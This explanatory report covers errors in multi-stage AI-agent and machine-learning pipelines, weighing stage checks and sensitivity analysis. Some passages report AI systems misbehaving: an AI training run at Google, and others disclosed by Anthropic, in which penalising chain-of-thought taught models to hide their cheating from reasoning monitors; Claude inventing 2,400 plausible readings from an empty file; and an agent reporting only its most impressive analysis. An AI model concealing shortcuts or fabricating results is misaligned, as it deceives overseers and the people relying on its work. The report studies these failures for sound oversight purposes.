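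The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test against cost data would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with medical records, which showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The fault lasted at least from 2013 to 2015, the period their records covered. The check needed only a count of chronic illnesses at each score, from data a hospital already holds.

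Arun (2026), in *Most pipeline monitoring checks if the job ran*, describes a failure at InMarket, an advertising data company. An advertising network renamed a field in the data it sent, without warning. InMarket's software used that field to match records, so matches began to fail. For 11 days the pipeline reported no errors while its audience counts, which clients used to set their budgets, were 40% wrong. A client noticed that its campaign was doing badly, and the engineers traced the problem to the renamed field.

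In the pump example, a renamed column stopped the program, and an agent could fix it in minutes. At InMarket the job kept running, presumably because the software treated the missing field as an empty one. Whether a renamed field is a nuisance or an 11-day error can therefore depend on how the code handles missing values. Arun's remedy is to compare the field names in incoming data with a stored list before processing it. He says this check would have caught the change in seconds.

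InMarket had a second failure when a data feed stopped but the folder for the day's files still existed. The software processed the empty folder, wrote an empty result and reported success. Three days of data were missing by the time a client saw zeroes on its dashboard. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude an empty file of sensor data, it reported 2,400 rows of plausible readings. An agent that did the same at InMarket would have replaced the zeroes with normal-looking numbers, and the client would not have seen anything wrong.

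AI companies have made similar mistakes when training their own models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may keep taking shortcuts but learn to stop mentioning them. Developers who rely on the reasoning therefore assume that training never scored it.

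The assumption that a model's written reasoning shows whether it is cheating failed in a training run at Google. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

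Google found these effects when it later analysed the run, which was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run without the fault, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

Anthropic had the same kind of fault on a larger scale and for longer. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* draws on the company's own disclosures. A technical error exposed the model's chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, to the scoring system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error had already affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, without anybody noticing. A separate error in Opus 4.6 had affected fewer than one episode in 10,000.

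It is unclear how much harm the larger error did. It affected only computer use, office work and a small set of science and technology tasks, and one commenter on the post argued that scores there would depend only on whether the model had finished the task. Others replied that an AI grader could easily mark down an answer if the model had written in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. Another commenter asked whether Claude had written the faulty code. Nobody in the discussion knew, so this case may belong with the agents' errors.

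The post suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the scoring system receives, which takes little effort. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%, so a reader who knew what to look for would almost certainly find the error. The same sample would have at most about a 1% chance of including an episode affected by the smaller error. For rare faults, the post proposes an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checks whether the score changes. A company could run this test on far more episodes than anybody could read.

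## The case for checking each stage before building on it

Most of the errors in these cases would have been quick to find at the stage where they began, but people noticed them a few hours to several years later. The obvious remedy is a stage check, which tests one stage's output against outside evidence before the next stage uses it.

Checking each stage before building on it helps because later stages depend on any mistake and also make it harder to find. In the pump example, a mechanic can check stage 1 with a handheld meter, which shows 12 mm/s for a pump recorded at 9.6 mm/s in the data. The ratio of 1.25 points to the calibration factor. After stage 5, the company sees only a repair schedule with 36 pumps. It might doubt the schedule because last year's records show about 100 failures, but a wrong time zone, a faulty join or a good year could also explain the difference.

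A single check at the end tests all five stages at once, and if it happens before anyone acts on the schedule, it prevents the same €270,000 loss. Because the pipeline is code, an agent can correct the factor and rerun everything fairly easily. The case for stage checks therefore depends on how much more often later work goes wrong when it builds on a mistake, and on how much harder the mistake becomes to find.

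### The compounding model and its limits

The simplest model of a long pipeline multiplies probabilities. Suppose each stage is right with probability *p*, the stages fail independently, and one error is enough to ruin the result. A pipeline of *n* stages is then right with probability *pⁿ*. With 20 stages that are each right 95% of the time:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If errors at each stage are independent, a 20-stage pipeline that is right 99% of the time at each stage produces a correct final result about 82% of the time. To raise that to 90%, each stage needs to be right about 99.5% of the time.

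Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, did this calculation for their own ten-stage pipeline, which uses Claude to review medical studies and combine the results. If each stage is 95% accurate, the whole pipeline is 60% accurate, but they think this substantially overstates the problem. People review the work at five points and correct some errors. Ordinary statistics software does the calculations, so the AI model adds no errors there. Many errors also don't grow, since a study that Claude wrongly excludes is just missing from the later stages. This last reason is the weakest, because missing studies can bias the result if Claude tends to exclude one kind. Lin and Yeh have not yet measured their pipeline's accuracy, so the true figure could be above or below 60%.

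The model can also be too pessimistic because some pipelines are harder than others. Suppose half of all pipelines have a 1% chance of an error at each stage and the other half have a 10% chance. Compounding the average of 5.5% over 20 stages predicts that 32% of pipelines succeed, but 47% do, because 82% of the easy ones succeed and only 12% of the hard ones. The failure rate among the pipelines still running also drops, from 5.5% at the first stage to about 2% after the twentieth, although no single pipeline has become more reliable.

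In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that agents might fail at a constant rate for each minute that a task would take a human. He offered this as a baseline, and has since concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish whether the rate falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a falling rate. Zhao also tested two AI models on an artificial task and on a version with twice as many steps. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the same first steps in the longer version, mostly because it came with longer lists to read.

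Errors also tend to cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap is probably because failed edits are more common on hard tasks. But in another analysis it cites, an agent that had just made an unusual tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to make another, even after controlling for the model and the task. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third.

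The overall effect on success rates is unclear. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. Independent compounding predicts about 33% for tasks four times as long, but the model completed 22.2%. Across the ten models in the study, however, success averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, a smaller drop than the fall to about 34% that compounding predicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes independent compounding as a useful but unconfirmed starting point. It also notes that long runs tend to end either well or very badly.

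*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds the possibility of recovery, with a model in which a run that contains an error either recovers or fails permanently. Suppose that at each stage an error has a 10% chance of ruining the run and a 10% chance of being found and corrected. Half of all errors then ruin the run. If checks raise the chance of correction to 40%, only a fifth do (0.10 ÷ 0.50). Stage checks can therefore make a long pipeline much more reliable even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

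### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how mistakes build up in real software. They took 280 stretches of history from 140 open-source Python projects and turned each into a chain of 20 requests, such as adding a function or changing how one behaves. For each request, the agent received a written description and the code it had left after the previous request, but it had no memory of writing that code. The researchers then ran hidden tests based on the project developers' own tests. They didn't tell the agent the result, and they moved on to the next request even if the code had failed.

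Ten agents each attempted every chain in this benchmark, BOBA-Bench, eight times. An agent completed a chain if its final code passed every hidden test. On average, the agents completed 51% of chains, ranging from 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Under a stricter count, every request had to pass when the agent submitted it, and no working test could break at any point. The average was then just under 40%. The compounding model is accurate here. Cuadron and Gupta calculated how often each agent made the first mistake in a chain, roughly 3% to 6% of requests, and compounded that rate over 20 requests. The predictions were only 0.6 to 2.9 points above the results of the agents' first attempts.

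The risk may still have changed within each chain. On the first attempt, all ten agents completed 46 of the chains and none completed 44 others, so the chains clearly differed in difficulty. As a result, the chains that remain free of mistakes are increasingly the easy ones. If the failure rate among them stays level, the requests may be getting harder as a chain goes on. Zhao describes this kind of ambiguity.

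The compounding model can't predict the 51% because that figure depends on what happens after a mistake. Agents made at least one mistake in 1,697 of the 2,800 first attempts. In 360 of those 1,697 attempts (21%), they had repaired every mistake by the end, usually without knowing that anything was wrong.

### What one unverified mistake does

Completion rates may be low because agents write code that is hard to extend. Cuadron and Gupta tested this in a separate experiment with eleven models. Each model attempted a request starting from code that had passed all the hidden tests so far, written either by the human developers or by the model itself. Opus 5.5 succeeded 96.5% of the time on human code and 95.9% on its own. Across the models, the success rate averaged about one point higher on human code, ranging from 3.6 points higher to 0.8 points lower. The experiment could only use places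 where the model had written fully correct code, so it may be weak evidence about the hardest projects.

In another experiment, researchers studied mistakes that nobody had pointed out. They used five models and kept each chain in one conversation, so the figures aren't comparable with the 51% above. When a model submitted a request as finished but had failed its hidden tests, the researchers let the model continue to the next request. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so the old mistake did not count twice.

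| Model | Next request failed, after verified work | Next request failed, after one unverified mistake | Same requests as in the previous column, starting from the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16.9% | 30.4% | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | not tested |

On average, the failure rate rose by 18 points after an unchecked mistake. But the requests that follow a mistake may be harder, because difficult changes to a project often come close together. To control for this, three models attempted the same requests again, starting from the developers' correct code, which did not contain the earlier mistake. The last column shows their results.

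For Kimi K3, the whole increase was due to the broken code. For Claude Fable 5, about half of the 18-point increase came from harder requests. The remaining 8.7 points could be due to chance, because the 95% interval runs from a decrease of 2.2 points to an increase of 20.4. GPT-6 Astra was in between, with 15.0 points due to the broken code. These later attempts were in fresh conversations, but that probably explains little of the difference. When three of the models continued from the broken code in a fresh conversation, the failure rate changed by at most about four points.

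The effect was still 14 to 26 points, with wide margins of error, when the next request didn't involve the same code as the failed one. A mistake in one part of a project can apparently cause problems in other parts, though the experiment doesn't show how.

In the main runs, the agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but requests submitted after a clean test run failed the hidden tests almost as often as requests in general (8.3% against 8.6%). Models asked to review finished code were right only 53% of the time. An agent's own tests and opinion are therefore a poor check on a stage, at least when the agent has no evidence beyond the request and the code.

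A stage check also needs to cover earlier stages. In 38.5% of the cases where an agent made its first mistake, the new feature worked and only something older had broken. In one case, GPT-5.6 had added three ways of registering a command in a program, two of which also worked when used alone. It was then asked to make the three work together. GPT-5.6 looked in the project's history for earlier behaviour it should preserve, saw that the feature was only one version old, and concluded that there was nothing to preserve. It rewrote the feature and passed the new test, but two tests from the previous request failed from then until the end of the chain.

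The same could happen if an agent working on stage 3 of the pump pipeline edited the conversion code in stage 1. The company would then have to repeat the mechanic's check.

### Telling the agent that something is wrong

Cuadron and Gupta then ran two versions of an experiment to test how much a minimal outside check would help. After a failed request, they told the agent that verification had failed and that it should fix the code, without saying what was wrong. The agent had one chance to fix it before the next request.

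| | One conversation for the whole chain | New conversation for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 | 10 |
| A chain is complete if | every request passes, after one repair at most | the final code passes every test |
| Completed without the message | 28% to 66% | 38% to 67% |
| Completed with the message | 41% to 78% | 45% to 74% |
| Gain for each model | 8 to 16 points | 1 to 22 points |

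With new conversations, as in the main benchmark, the average rose from 51% to 59%. The gain was statistically clear for seven of the ten models.

The one-conversation experiment also gives the best evidence that a repair helps the next request. After a successful repair, the next request failed only 3.4% to 12.4% of the time, about as often as after verified work. That comparison favours repair, since the mistakes that agents fixed were probably less serious. In a fairer comparison that includes every mistake, fixed or not, the next request failed 15.1% to 24.7% of the time with the message and 21.8% to 30.4% without it. For each model, the message prevented 6 to 11 failures per 100 requests, even though more than half of the repairs didn't work.

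The models repaired more mistakes when the message was more specific. In the one-conversation runs, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their mistakes after the bare message and about 46% after a message that named the failing tests. Repeating the bare message up to eight times raised the repair rate to between 54% and 59%, with little gain after the fourth. For a pump pipeline, this suggests reporting that a pump at 12 mm/s appears as 9.6 in the data, rather than only that stage 1 failed its check.

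These experiments show the value of an outside check more clearly than the value of an early one. Cuadron and Gupta did not test an agent that was told about all its mistakes after request 20 and then given time to fix them. The lower failure rate on the next request suggests that early repair prevents some new mistakes, but late repair might still have recovered much of the loss.

The results also apply only partly to machine learning. BOBA-Bench covers Python software, not model training, and mistakes left unverified in it cause later requests to fail their own tests. A stale calibration factor would not cause such failures, because the later stages of the pump pipeline work correctly on wrong data. A machine learning pipeline probably depends even more on outside evidence, since it gives fewer signs that something is wrong.

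### How later work hides a wrong figure

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested whether later work makes a mistake harder to see by planting wrong figures in a chain of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent took figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report of 300 to 500 words, and the fourth reviewed it. Each later agent received only the text from the agent before it, so the reviewer could check whether the report was consistent but not whether it was true.

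Across 140 questions, the researchers altered 346 figures just after the first agent finished. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They illustrate the problem with a wrong cost figure for Boeing, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second agent uses it to calculate an 8.3% rise in costs, the third attributes the rise to supply chain problems, and the fourth approves the analysis as well reasoned.

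They then asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims in the text from each stage, without access to the filings. It flagged 72.0% of the altered figures after the first stage, 60.4% after the second, 53.2% after the third and 50.9% in the final report. The detection rate of a simple program that compared the numbers with the correct ones also fell, from 91.9% to 67.1%. Both rates fell most when the second agent turned the figures into calculations.

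Some of this decline may have occurred because the altered figures were no longer in the final report for GPT-4o to find. In a later experiment with a different model, agents dropped or changed 39.3% of the altered figures before the final report, even without any checks. The report may still have been wrong, though, because a conclusion based on a wrong figure can remain after the figure is gone.

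The later experiment varied when checks took place. With no checks, 60.7% of the altered figures remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end. With a check after each of the first three agents, only 16.2% remained, and the share of reports without any altered figure rose from 20.0% to 68.6%. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

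The experiment can't support that conclusion, because timing wasn't the only difference between the checks. The stage checks passed corrections on to the next agent, while the final check could only flag errors after it was too late to correct them. Since the final check couldn't change the report, the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% can only be variation between runs. The 16.2% is evidence that correcting errors works better than not correcting them. A fair test of timing would have let the final check send the report back for correction.

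The program that compared numbers gives a better idea of how much checking early helps. It found 91.9% of the altered figures after the first stage and 67.1% in the final report, an advantage of about 25 percentage points for checking early. The real advantage is smaller if some of the altered figures no longer appeared in the final report.

The stage checks also had reference values to compare the figures with, but a company that had the current calibration factor on file could simply use it in the pipeline. Checking without reference values is harder. Of the models that looked for errors after the first stage, Qwen3.5-397B did best, finding 87.0% of them, while Llama 3 70B found 51.4%. The models caught 71% to 98% of the wrong percentages but 49% to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts, because a wrong amount can still be plausible for a large company. A calibration factor of 1.0 is just as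 plausible. Singh and Pawar don't report how often the models flagged correct figures, so it is unclear how useful they would be in practice.

The agents in the study ran on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2024 and 2025. Current models would probably notice more, so the percentages are likely out of date. The underlying problem would remain, because even a very capable reviewer can't check a figure against a filing it hasn't received.

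### Multiplying the escape probabilities

Singh and Pawar also built a Markov model, in which a process moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Their states are a raw figure, a calculation based on it, a sentence in a report, and an error nobody can see any more. They used the share of altered figures that each stage's check missed as the probability of moving to the next state.

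| Check after | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (raw figures) | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Agent 2 (calculations) | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Agent 3 (report) | 10.7% | 89.3% |

Multiplying the last column gives the predicted share of figures that escape all three checks:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The predicted survival rate was 10.6%, but the measured rate was 16.2%. The researchers attribute the gap to rounding and format changes that confused the checks. But their data suggest a larger problem, since at least one check caught 76.9% of the figures, so 23.1% escaped all three, more than twice the predicted share. The measured survival rate was lower than that, presumably because some of the figures that escaped dropped out of the text anyway.

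The first check caught 75.4% alone, and the other two together added only 1.5 points, or about 6% of the figures that the first had missed. The multiplication assumed that the second check would catch 51.7% of those, because it treated the checks as independent, as the compounding model does with errors. In fact, the later checks mostly caught figures that the first had already flagged. Repeating a check adds little if it keeps missing the same things.

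The experiment's design exaggerates this a little because every error entered at the first stage, so the later checks had nothing new to find. In a real pipeline, each stage can add errors. In the pump pipeline, a handheld meter can confirm the calibration factor in stage 1, but checking the time zone in stage 2 requires different evidence, such as a repair whose exact time a mechanic remembers.

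### What stage checks cost

Running a check can be very cheap. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that one run of their hidden tests cost about a tenth of a cent in computing. Each run typically took 16 to 17 seconds. The estimate leaves out the cost of writing the tests, which the projects' developers had already written. For the pump pipeline, somebody would have to find the current calibration certificate or send a mechanic to a pump, which would cost far more than the computing.

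With a new conversation for each request, repairing the mistakes that checks found added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, depending on the model. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point by 3 to 9 percentage points, probably because the agent no longer had the conversation in which it wrote the code. Naming the failing tests made repairs more successful but also more likely to break a working test. Opus 5.5 fixed 44.5% of its mistakes when the message named the tests, compared with 16.8% when it didn't, but it broke a working test in 12.0% of repairs instead of 7.2%, so repairs need to be checked too.

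The stage checks in the financial study had a different side effect. In 87 of the 266 cases where they caught a wrong figure, the next agent left it out instead of correcting it, which left a gap in the report. An AI judge gave these reports an average of 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for reports with only a final check. But the judge rated consistency and could not tell whether the figures were true, so a fluent report based on a wrong number could score higher than a correct one with a gap.

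False alarms are another drawback, because an agent may spoil correct work while trying to fix it. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by sometimes telling the agent that a correct request had failed. They used 100 chains, with one conversation per chain.

| | GPT-6 Astra, chains completed | GPT-5.6, chains completed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 49 | 44 |
| Check without false alarms | 64 | 60 |
| False alarm on 10% of correct requests | 64 | 58 |
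| False alarm on 50% of correct requests | 53 | 47 |

Occasional false alarms did little harm, since about 98% of them left the code correct. But at the highest false-alarm rate, responding to them took up about a third of all model calls, and the check lost most of its benefit. Agents that started a new conversation for each repair were more easily misled, and false alarms broke their working code in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases. With false alarms on half of the correct requests, Opus 5.5 completed 67 chains, compared with 69 without any check. In a pump pipeline, a check that often rejected correct readings might lead an agent to change a correct calibration factor.

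Checking can also be too frequent. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested checks on single steps within a coding task, such as opening a file or editing a line. In each check, a model chose the best of several possible next steps without outside evidence, so these checks were weaker than the stage checks described here. On 500 tasks, an agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5% without checks. Checking every step raised this to 76.0% but cost 2.32 times as much as running without checks. Checking only the closing steps, about 4% of the total, gave 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost of running without checks.

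The differences in success are small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in cost is large. Checks at regular intervals worked less well than checks on the final steps, just before the agent handed over its work. This is a reason to check a machine learning pipeline's data at the end of each stage rather than check every command the agent runs.

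## The case for ranking assumptions by their effect on the result

Every stage check needs outside evidence, which takes time to find. The pump example has five unchecked assumptions, but a real pipeline of that kind could easily rely on several hundred, including minor ones such as how the software rounds a timestamp. A company with time for ten checks has to leave nearly all of them unchecked. The case for ranking is that most assumptions barely affect the result, so if the company picks the right ten, leaving the rest unchecked does little harm.

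Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*, give an arithmetical reason to expect that only a few inputs to a calculation have a large effect on its result. Inputs, alone or in combination, account for shares of the variation in the result. The shares add up to 100%, so no more than ten of them can be as large as 10%, whether the calculation has 20 inputs or 2,000. They acknowledge that if a hundred inputs contribute 1% each, none stands out and a ranking is no help. They say that a few inputs usually do stand out, but they base this on experience and not on a measured result.

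Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when its inputs change. *The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper, lists finding where new data would reduce uncertainty the most as one purpose of the analysis. A company that can make only a few checks needs to know this. The methods come from engineering, environmental science and economics. They should carry over to a machine learning pipeline, which also turns a list of values into a result, but each run can require much more computation.

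### Error propagation

The simplest method treats the pipeline as a function *f* of its inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, with result *Y*. A small error in one input changes the result by roughly the size of the error times the slope of *f* in that direction. If the errors are independent, their variances add up:

Var(*Y*) ≈ Σ(∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*)²*σᵢ*²

Here *σᵢ* is the standard deviation of input *i*, or the typical size of its error, and ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* is the slope. An input matters if the product of the two is large, so a very uncertain input with a slope of zero contributes nothing.

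In stage 1 of the pump pipeline, the vibration is the calibration factor times the raw sensor reading. Suppose an engineer believes the factor is 1.25, give or take 0.1, and that a raw reading of 9.6 is right to within 0.5. The slope for the factor is the raw reading, so the factor contributes (9.6 × 0.1)² ≈ 0.92 to the variance. The slope for the reading is the factor, so the reading contributes (1.25 × 0.5)² ≈ 0.39. The total variance is 1.31, which means a typical error of about 1.1 mm/s. Because 70% of the variance comes from the factor, the engineer should check it before buying a better sensor.

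The formula uses slopes at a single point, so it works only if the function is nearly straight over the range of likely errors. The failure limit of 10 mm/s breaks this condition. With the stale factor of 1.0, a pump with a raw reading of 9.6 counts as healthy, and a tiny change in the factor leaves it healthy. The slope is zero, so the formula would give the factor no influence on the label, even though changing the factor to 1.25 changes the label to failing.

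### Interactions and the Sobol indices

Analysts often vary one input at a time instead of using slopes. They try a low and a high value for that input, hold the others at their assumed values, and record how far the result moves. This would catch the changed label, but it misses interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

The standard example is *Y* = *X*₁*X*₂, where the two inputs are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. If the analyst holds either input at 0 and varies the other, *Y* is always 0. The test makes both inputs appear unimportant, although together they produce all of *Y*'s variance, which is 1.

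Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, deals with this by letting all the inputs vary and giving each input two indices. The first-order index is

*Sᵢ* = Var(E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*]) / Var(*Y*)

where E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*] is the average result when input *i* has a known value and everything else varies. It is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody learned that input alone. The total index is

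*Tᵢ* = E[Var(*Y* | *X*₋*ᵢ*)] / Var(*Y*)

where *X*₋*ᵢ* means every input except *i*. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if somebody learned everything else.

To find *S*₁ for the product *X*₁*X*₂, suppose *X*₁ has the known value *x*. The average of *xX*₂ is 0 for every *x*, so the averages do not vary and *S*₁ = 0. To find *T*₁, suppose instead that *X*₂ has the known value *x*. The variance of *xX*₁ is then *x*², which averages 1 over all values of *X*₂, so *T*₁ = 1. By symmetry, *S*₂ = 0 and *T*₂ = 1. The total indices add up to 2 because both include the interaction between *X*₁ and *X*₂.

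A high first-order index means that checking an assumption will narrow the result even if nobody checks anything else. A company needs the total index to decide which assumptions to skip. Saltelli and colleagues prove in their textbook that an input has no influence anywhere in its range if and only if its total index is zero, whereas an input with a first-order index of zero may still matter a great deal.

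The pump pipeline could easily contain such an interaction. Suppose the agent assumes there are enough crews for 100 repairs, but there are only enough for 40. With the stale calibration factor, the schedule contains 36 repairs, which the crews can complete. An analyst who corrected only the number of crews would see no effect. With the right factor, the schedule contains 90 repairs, and 50 of them will be late.

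Moving one input at a time is common despite this weakness. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42% did not properly explore the possible combinations of inputs. They illustrate the problem with ten inputs, whose possible combinations form a ten-dimensional cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the cube, and that ball fills only 0.25% of it.

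The 42% figure depends on judgement. In the preprint, *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), the reviewers counted 57 papers (20%) that had clearly varied one input at a time in a nonlinear model. Including papers whose methods or models were unclear raised the share to 65%. A flawed method doesn't prove that a paper's conclusion is wrong, since the model may have only weak interactions. Varying one input at a time is enough when a model is linear, but the reviewers could confirm that the model was linear in only about 7% of the papers.

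### The result to measure

Any of these methods can rank the calibration factor last if the analyst measures the wrong result. Suppose the agent reruns the pump pipeline with factors of 1.0 and 1.25 and compares recall. It gets 90% both times, because the test labels change along with the factor. A ranking based on recall would therefore put the learning rate above the calibration factor, which would appear to have no effect.

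If the agent compares the number of failing pumps it finds, it gets 36 and 90, so the factor has a very large effect. An analysis of a machine learning pipeline should therefore measure the decision that people will act on, such as the list of pumps to repair, as well as the model's score. The agent only has to show that the repair list depends on the factor, so that somebody finds the current calibration certificate. It can do this without knowing the true factor.

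### The cost of the runs

The obvious way to estimate a first-order index is to fix an input at 1,000 different values and run the model 1,000 times for each. That takes a million runs for one index. Saltelli and colleagues describe a much cheaper design in their textbook:

1. The analyst draws two random tables, A and B, each with *N* rows. Every row contains a value for each of the *k* inputs.
2. For each input, the analyst makes another table by copying B and replacing that input's column with the one from A.
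3. The analyst runs the model on every row of all *k* + 2 tables.

A and a mixed table share the values of only one input, so if their results rise and fall together, that input has a strong effect of its own. B and the mixed table share the values of every other input, and comparing their results gives the total index. The design needs *N*(*k* + 2) runs, which is 500 × 14 = 7,000 for *k* = 12 inputs and *N* = 500.

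A screening method introduced in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (Morris, 1991) needs far fewer. The analyst starts from a random set of values and runs the model. They then move one input by a fixed step Δ, run the model again, leave that input where it is, and move the next one. Each move gives an elementary effect, the change in the result divided by the step:

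*EEᵢ* = [*f*(*x* with *xᵢ* moved by Δ) − *f*(*x*)] / Δ

A path that moves each of 12 inputs once takes 13 runs, so 10 paths take 130. This method also moves one input at a time, but it does so from many starting points, so it picks up interactions. For *Y* = *X*₁*X*₂, the elementary effect of *X*₁ is the current value of *X*₂, which is positive on some paths and negative on others. These effects would cancel out in a plain average, so analysts now rank inputs by the average size of the effect, ignoring its sign. According to the textbook, this average is a good substitute for the total index. Morris points out another advantage, that the method doesn't assume only a few inputs matter.

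Ten paths is a common choice, and the user guide to AFRY's scenario-modelling software says that various experimenters have had good results with ten paths and four possible values per input. Ten effects per input give only a rough ranking, but the main purpose is to discard inputs that barely affect the result.

For an ordinary formula, 7,000 runs take seconds. If every run has to retrain a model, the cost looks different.

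| Time per run, on one machine | Morris screening, 130 runs | Saltelli design, 7,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 11 hours | 24 days |
| 1 hour | 5 days | 292 days |
| 1 day | 130 days | 19 years |

The agent that spent a night improving a small training script used five-minute runs, so it could have screened 12 assumptions in about a night. Runs can also be done in parallel, so a company with 100 machines could finish the Saltelli design in three days if each run took an hour. For a model that takes a day to train, even screening probably requires too much compute, and a few well-chosen reruns are more realistic.

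Several measures reduce the computation needed. Changing the electricity price or the number of crews doesn't require retraining, because those values enter the pump pipeline after the model is finished. An analyst can also screen all the inputs with the Morris method and then apply the Saltelli design to the rest, as the textbook recommends. With three inputs left, 500 × 5 = 2,500 runs would be enough. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020) found in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* that estimates of the total index improve when more of the runs go to the most important inputs. A sequential version of Morris screening also reduces the number of runs, according to mogp-emulator's *Procedure*, a software guide to the method.

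Another option is to change several inputs at once. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) reviews such methods, including sequential bifurcation, in which the analyst splits a group in two only if changing the whole group affects the result. If exactly one of 12 assumptions matters, a baseline run and four more are enough to find it. However, two influential inputs in the same group may push the result in opposite directions and cancel out.

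Unlike most simulations, training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs with identical assumptions can give different models. The analyst needs to repeat the baseline a few times first, because an assumption whose effect is no larger than the difference between those repeats can't be ranked reliably.

The runs may also expose faults that nobody was looking for. Saltelli and colleagues write in their review that analysts who vary all of a model's inputs together usually find errors in it. Their experience is with simulation models, but agent-written code that has been run only on its default values seems at least as likely to contain such errors.

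### Choices with no scale

Many assumptions are choices rather than numbers, so an agent can't test them by changing a value slightly. For example, it has to pick a definition of failure, a way to fill gaps in the readings and a rule for excluding faulty sensors. A multiverse analysis lists the defensible options for each choice, runs the pipeline with every combination and reports all the results. Five choices with three options each give 3⁵ = 243 results. If nearly all of them lead to the same repair list, the choices hardly matter. If the lists fall into two distinct groups, the analyst can look for the choice that separates them.

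This is a good defence against agents that try several analyses and report the most impressive one, as GPT-6-Luna did with the minimum wage data. Readers won't be impressed by one significant result if they can see that only 12 of the 243 analyses gave one.

Twelve choices with two options each give 4,096 combinations. A textbook by Saltelli and colleagues includes a design that needs only 32 runs for 12 such choices. Each option appears in 16 of the runs, and for any three choices, all eight combinations of options appear equally often. Comparing the average result of the 16 runs with one option to that of the other 16 therefore isolates the effect of that choice, even if pairs of choices interact.

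The textbook's worked exercise also shows that such a comparison can miss an effect that two inputs produce together. Each input is either −1 or 1, and the results follow the formula *Y* = *X*₁ + 2*X*₂ + 3*X*₃ + 4*X*₇*X*₁₂. The design correctly gives effects of 1, 2 and 3 for the first three inputs and 0 for the others. But the largest effect comes from *X*₇ and *X*₁₂ together, and the analyst finds it only by also comparing runs where the two inputs agree with runs where they differ. Several pairs share the same pattern across the 32 runs, so identifying the right pair takes further runs.

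A multiverse analysis can also mislead by treating every option as equally good. A reader who saw the postal voting estimates under both the old and the new definition might conclude that the truth lay between the two, although the old definition was out of date. The analysis would have shown that the definition mattered, but somebody would still have had to look up the law to know which one applied.

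### Dependence on a few data points

Sometimes a result depends on a few rows of data. Suppose a new maintenance method saves an average of €2 per pump across 1,000 pumps, or €2,000 in total. If five of those pumps saved €500 each, the other 995 lost a total of €500, so removing just 0.5% of the data would turn the average saving into a loss.

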